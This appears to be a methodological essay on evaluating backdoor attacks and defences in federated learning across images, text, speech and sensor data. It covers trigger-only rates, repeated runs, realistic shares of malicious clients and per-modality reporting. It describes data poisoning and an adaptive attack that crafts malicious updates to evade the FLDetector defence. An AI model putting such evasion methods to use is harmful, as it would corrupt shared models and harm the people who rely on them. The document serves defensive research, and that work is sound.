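| Use natural client splits and realistic shares of malicious clients | Testing a threat that no real system faces |
| Tune on one set of tasks and test on others | Fitting the method to its own test |
| Let the attacker adapt to the defence | Beating only attackers who have never heard of it |
| Publish results for each modality | Hiding a failure in an average |

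### Scope, datasets and networks

A usable scope statement names the data, the task, the type of network, the attacker's powers and the measure of success. For example: "With up to 5% malicious clients, this rule keeps the success rate of fixed patches on small photographs within three points of the trigger-only rate." Researchers should also state whether they expect only the possibility of an attack to carry over, or its success rate or rank as well.

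A team should write down the scope of its claim before running the experiments, because afterwards it knows which results came out well. A narrow scope is acceptable. Arp and colleagues counted a pitfall as absent if a paper had narrowed its claims to allow for it.

Testing two datasets and two networks gives four combinations per modality, which helps show how much results vary within each one. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% in one image experiment and to 40% in one text experiment. If the other three image combinations give 8%, 35% and 45%, the gap within images is as large as the gap between the two modalities, so the first two results are weak evidence that images and text differ. Using the same type of network for several modalities, as Feng and Stiller did for speech and faces, also removes network type as a possible cause of any difference.

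The two datasets should come from different sources. For sensor data, that means different devices and different wearers.

### Triggers that suit the data

Each modality needs one trigger that resembles the image patch, such as a rare word or a short tone, so that results can be compared with those on images. It also needs one that uses a feature specific to that modality, such as a sentence structure, a room echo or a wrist movement. Testing only rare words would have missed ONION's failure against triggers based on grammatical structure.

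The attacks should also be about equally strong before anyone adds a defence. In Feng and Stiller's results, replacing plain averaging with Multi-Krum lowered the ASR of CACTUS by 95 points on speech and by 30 points on faces. The attack on faces had reached only 32% with plain averaging, so its ASR could not have fallen much further, and the difference between the two drops doesn't show that Multi-Krum protects speech three times as well. Researchers can adjust the trigger or the amount of poison until each undefended attack reaches, say, 90%. They should then report how many poisoned examples this took, both as a number and as a share, because the amount needed is itself a result.

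### What the attack or defence really added

The trigger-only rate allows a simple correction:

$$\text{added effect} = \text{ASR} - \text{trigger-only rate}$$

Suppose an attack reaches 75% on text and 60% on speech, but the triggers alone reach 40% and 2% on models trained without attackers. Poisoning then added 35 points on text and 58 on speech, so its effect was larger on speech even though the total was higher on text. Measuring the effect of the triggers alone takes almost no computing time for a team that, like Feng and Stiller, has already trained such models.

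An evaluation must also report clean accuracy, because a defence can appear to have removed the backdoor when it has left the model giving every input the same label. This failure is obvious from the accuracy for each class.

An evaluation must also compare a new defence with a simple alternative. Khan and colleagues compared FedRecover, which estimates what honest clients would have sent, with retraining from scratch on honest clients only. When both methods could request the same small number of real updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy and retraining about 80%. If the repaired model had been compared only with the poisoned one, FedRecover would still have looked successful.

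### Repeated runs

For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval for the true mean is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. If three runs give an ASR of 40%, 55% and 70%, the mean is 55% and the interval runs from 18% to 92%. Five runs with the same spread would narrow it to between 36% and 74%. The formula assumes that results cluster around the mean. Backdoor results often don't, since an attack may work almost fully in one run and not at all in the next, so a paper should also list the individual runs.

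Feng and Stiller's main table reports averages over three runs without a measure of spread. The large gaps are probably real, but a lead of two or three points may be due to chance.

In federated experiments, each repeat should use a new random choice of clients and, if the split is artificial, a new split. When two defences are compared, both should be tested on the same random choices, so that neither gets an easier set of clients. More runs won't make up for unsuitable data, though. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a benchmark can give the same score each time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure.

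### Clients and attackers

Khan and colleagues found that around half of the 50 defence papers they surveyed gave every client similar data, and only 24% simulated the large populations of phones or other devices that federated learning often serves. Handwriting and posts have natural splits, and researchers can also divide speech by speaker and movement data by wearer.

The share of malicious clients has to fit the system. Twenty per cent is a common choice, but on the StackOverflow dataset it amounts to about 60,000 people's devices. Chen and colleagues recommend between 1% and 10%. If ten hospitals train a model together, though, a single malicious hospital already makes up 10%. A study can cover both large and small systems by reporting results over a range of shares.

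The share also changes how useful a detector is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious clients and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

| Malicious share of 10,000 clients | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 80 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 |

The detector is the same in both rows, but half of the clients it would exclude in the second row are honest. Arp and colleagues call overlooking this the base rate fallacy.

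An evaluation should also state whether the malicious clients all hold the same data. Dao and colleagues found that this makes a large difference, but most papers ignore it. Evaluations should also report results for individual clients, because an average ASR of 10% could mean that the backdoor works a tenth of the time on every client, or that it always works on a tenth of them and never on the rest. Only 4% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey measured results for individual clients.

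### Tuning, and attackers who adapt

Researchers can unintentionally tune a method's settings to its test data. In CACTUS, two numbers control the weight of the attack's extra training goals. Feng and Stiller set them to 0.10 and 0.025 for speech and device data, 0.20 and 0.25 for text, and 1 and 0 for faces. Their paper doesn't say how they chose these values. If they chose them by comparing attack results on the test inputs, the reported rates are higher than an attacker could expect on a new task, where the settings would have to be guessed.

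A fair test requires a fixed procedure for choosing settings, though the settings may differ between text and sound. A team could develop its method on images and text, write down how to choose each setting from training data alone, and then apply that procedure to speech and sensor data. Ideally, someone else holds the final test set, as the evaluators did in the TrojAI competition.

An evaluation must also let the attacker respond to the defence. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the surveyed papers tested their defence only with simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels. The choice among stronger attacks also matters. On unevenly divided Fashion-MNIST, a model defended by trimmed mean had 59% accuracy after one attack and 51% after another that adjusts its direction to the data.

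Khan and colleagues then wrote an attack specifically for FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates differ too much from a prediction. Their malicious client calculates the same prediction û and sends

$$u = \hat{u} + r\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where d is a harmful direction and r is the average distance between predicted and actual updates. The malicious update is then about as far from its prediction as an ordinary one. In all but one of the combinations of dataset, training algorithm and attacker share that they tried, FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it had previously caught them all.

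Evaluators have to work out this adaptation separately for each modality. An attacker facing an ultrasound filter can switch to an audible sound, and one facing a defence that deletes words can rewrite whole sentences. The attacker must still stay within the stated threat model. Attack papers should likewise give the defender a chance to adapt.

### Worked example: what an average hides

CACTUS's four average attack success rates (51.2% on speech, 71.1% on text, 25.7% on device data and 20.3% on faces) have a mean of 42.1%, which is at least nine percentage points from each of them. The mean also depends on which datasets the researchers included. Adding a second text dataset with the same result would raise it to 47.9% without any change in the attack.

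In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues repeat an objection to such averages from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. The two scores have "the same range, but not the same meaning". Similarly, an attack success rate of 20% could be a nuisance in a photo app but a serious problem in a malware detector.

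Averages also hide changes in rank. Over the four kinds of data, BadNets averages 26.5% and LP-Attack 17.3%, but BadNets is well ahead on text and behind on faces. A team that used the overall average to choose the strongest attack for its tests would choose the weaker one for faces.

It is tempting to conclude that faces favour LP-Attack. The results for separate aggregation rules suggest something else. In this table, BadNets comes first in each cell and LP-Attack second:

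| | Speech | Text | Device data | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine rules | 1.4%, 1.8% | 75.6%, 44.5% | 23.2%, 8.5% | 5.6%, 14.2% |
| FedAvg | 1.8%, 1.1% | 76.5%, 37.4% | 42.3%, 7.6% | 4.5%, 3.5% |
| Krum | 0.8%, 4.1% | 69.8%, 75.2% | 4.3%, 22.3% | 3.0%, 72.2% |

BadNets has the higher ASR on all four kinds of data under FedAvg, and LP-Attack does under Krum. The ranking under each of these rules therefore carries over, and much of the apparent reversal between text and faces comes from averaging over rules. Without Krum, LP-Attack's lead on faces shrinks from 8.6 points to one. Several of the gaps on speech and faces are too small to be very informative after three runs, but the example shows why a paper should report results for every combination of modality and rule, at least in an appendix.

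If a paper reports a single summary number, the worst case is more useful than the average. For a defence, that is the highest attack success rate it allowed in any modality.

### Worked example: three successes out of three

Suppose a defence works on images, text and speech. If modalities were a random sample from some large population, and the defence failed on a share p of that population, the chance of three successes in a row would be (1 − p)³. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

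$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Even under this generous assumption, three successes out of three are compatible with failure on up to 63% of modalities. Ten out of ten would lower that bound to 26%. Getting it below 10% would take 29 out of 29, and nobody could list that many distinct modalities to test.

The assumption is also false. Researchers choose images, text and speech because the data are public and the tools exist. Raji and colleagues describe similar choices in the making of GLUE, a well-known set of language tests. Its designers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. A method may well do better on data that many people have already worked with.

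Raji and colleagues go further and argue that adding more datasets can't turn a benchmark into a test of general ability. That is a fair objection to any protocol, including this one. Testing more modalities can show that a method works on more kinds of data, but a claim of general effectiveness also needs a reason to expect the method to work that doesn't depend on pixels, words or sound waves. Evaluators can then focus on the cases where that reason is most likely to fail.

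### Objections

The most practical objection is the amount of work. Four modalities with two datasets, two networks and five runs each require 80 training runs for a single attack against a single defence. Three attacks and three defences bring the total to 720. Better software can shorten the process. Dao and colleagues train simulated clients in parallel, which made their toolkit more than seven times as fast as an earlier one on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients per round. Several steps add very little work, including the scope statement, the trigger-only rate and separate results for each modality. Expertise is harder to do without, because a team that knows only images may build a poor audio attack and then report that audio is safe. A team that can't run all the tests can still make a narrower claim.

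Researchers can test on a wider choice of data without making papers harder to compare if they keep CIFAR-10 as one of the datasets and agree on equally standard ones for text, speech and sensors. Raji and colleagues recount that before the US government's FERET database of the 1990s, few face-recognition algorithms had reported results on a common set of images, so nobody could make an informed comparison. However, results on CIFAR-10 are already less comparable than they look. Dao and colleagues found that some federated papers let an attacker take part in one round, others at fixed intervals and others in every round of an attack, so two results on CIFAR-10 may have little in common beyond the images.

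A stronger objection is that images are a convenient test bed for a mechanism that all neural networks share. The theory of spare capacity in networks gives this idea some support. Fang and colleagues note that the large convolutional networks that first succeeded on ImageNet went on to improve many other vision tasks, and they suggest that early advances may have carried over more widely than later ones. Something similar could be true of backdoors, since the basic dirty-label attack works on nearly every kind of data, while attacks and defences refined on CIFAR-10 give much more mixed results.

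The test bed argument is reasonable for the claim that networks can learn triggers. It is much weaker for a ranking of defences, because the ranking depends on details such as volume normalisation or how people's handwriting varies. Researchers also need to test whether image benchmarks are a good stand-in for other data. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) mentions the same concern about small models that stand in for large ones on reasoning benchmarks. For backdoors, a team could use its image results to predict which of several defences will do best on speech, publish the prediction, and then run the speech test.

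The last objection, that a narrow claim needs only narrow evidence, is correct. A paper about patches on small photographs doesn't need a speech experiment, and one about whether an attack is possible at all may need only a single working case. But the narrow claim has to appear in the title and abstract, where most readers will look, as well as in a paragraph on limitations. Even the limitations are often missing, since the papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. A narrow claim also needs the trigger-only rate, repeated runs and an adaptive attacker to establish whether the result is right for the data the team tested.

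### What a study with a small budget could run

A small team with one graphics card and a new defence for classifiers should test it on images and one other modality, preferably the one on which the defence is most likely to fail. That would be text if the defence blurs its input, or speech if it relies on changing the input's brightness or volume.

With speech as the second modality, the team could develop its method on CIFAR-10 and Speech Commands and keep GTSRB traffic signs and VoxCeleb1 speaker identification for the final test. It could train one network on all four datasets and a second network on only the two test datasets. That makes six combinations, and each modality still has two datasets and two networks. Each combination needs seven kinds of run:

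| Training | Defence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | Clean accuracy and trigger-only rates |
| Clean | Yes | Accuracy that the defence costs |
| Patch-like trigger | No | Strength of the attack |
| Patch-like trigger | Yes | Effect of the defence |
| Native trigger | No | Strength of the attack |
| Native trigger | Yes | Effect of the defence |
| Attack adapted to the defence | Yes | Effect against an informed attacker |

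With five repeats, this comes to 210 runs, which would take 105 hours, or less than five days, at half an hour each. For a federated defence, the team should replace the traffic signs with FEMNIST, divided by writer, replace speaker identification with a second set of spoken commands, and divide the speech data by speaker. Those runs could take many times longer. If time runs short, it is better to drop the second modality than the repeats or the controls, because a well-controlled result on images is more useful than an uncertain one on images and speech.

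If the defence succeeds, the team may claim that the defence kept the ASR close to the trigger-only rate on two image and two speech datasets, against the triggers tested and an attacker who knew the defence. The team should report the worst result as well as the typical one, and say that the development datasets are weaker evidence than the other two. It may say that it expects the defence to work on text if it can explain why, but it should call text and sensor data untested. It shouldn't call the defence general or independent of modality.

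If the defence works on images but fails on speech, the study is still worth publishing because it refutes any claim that the defence works on every kind of data. Results from the second network also give a first indication of whether the architecture caused the failure.
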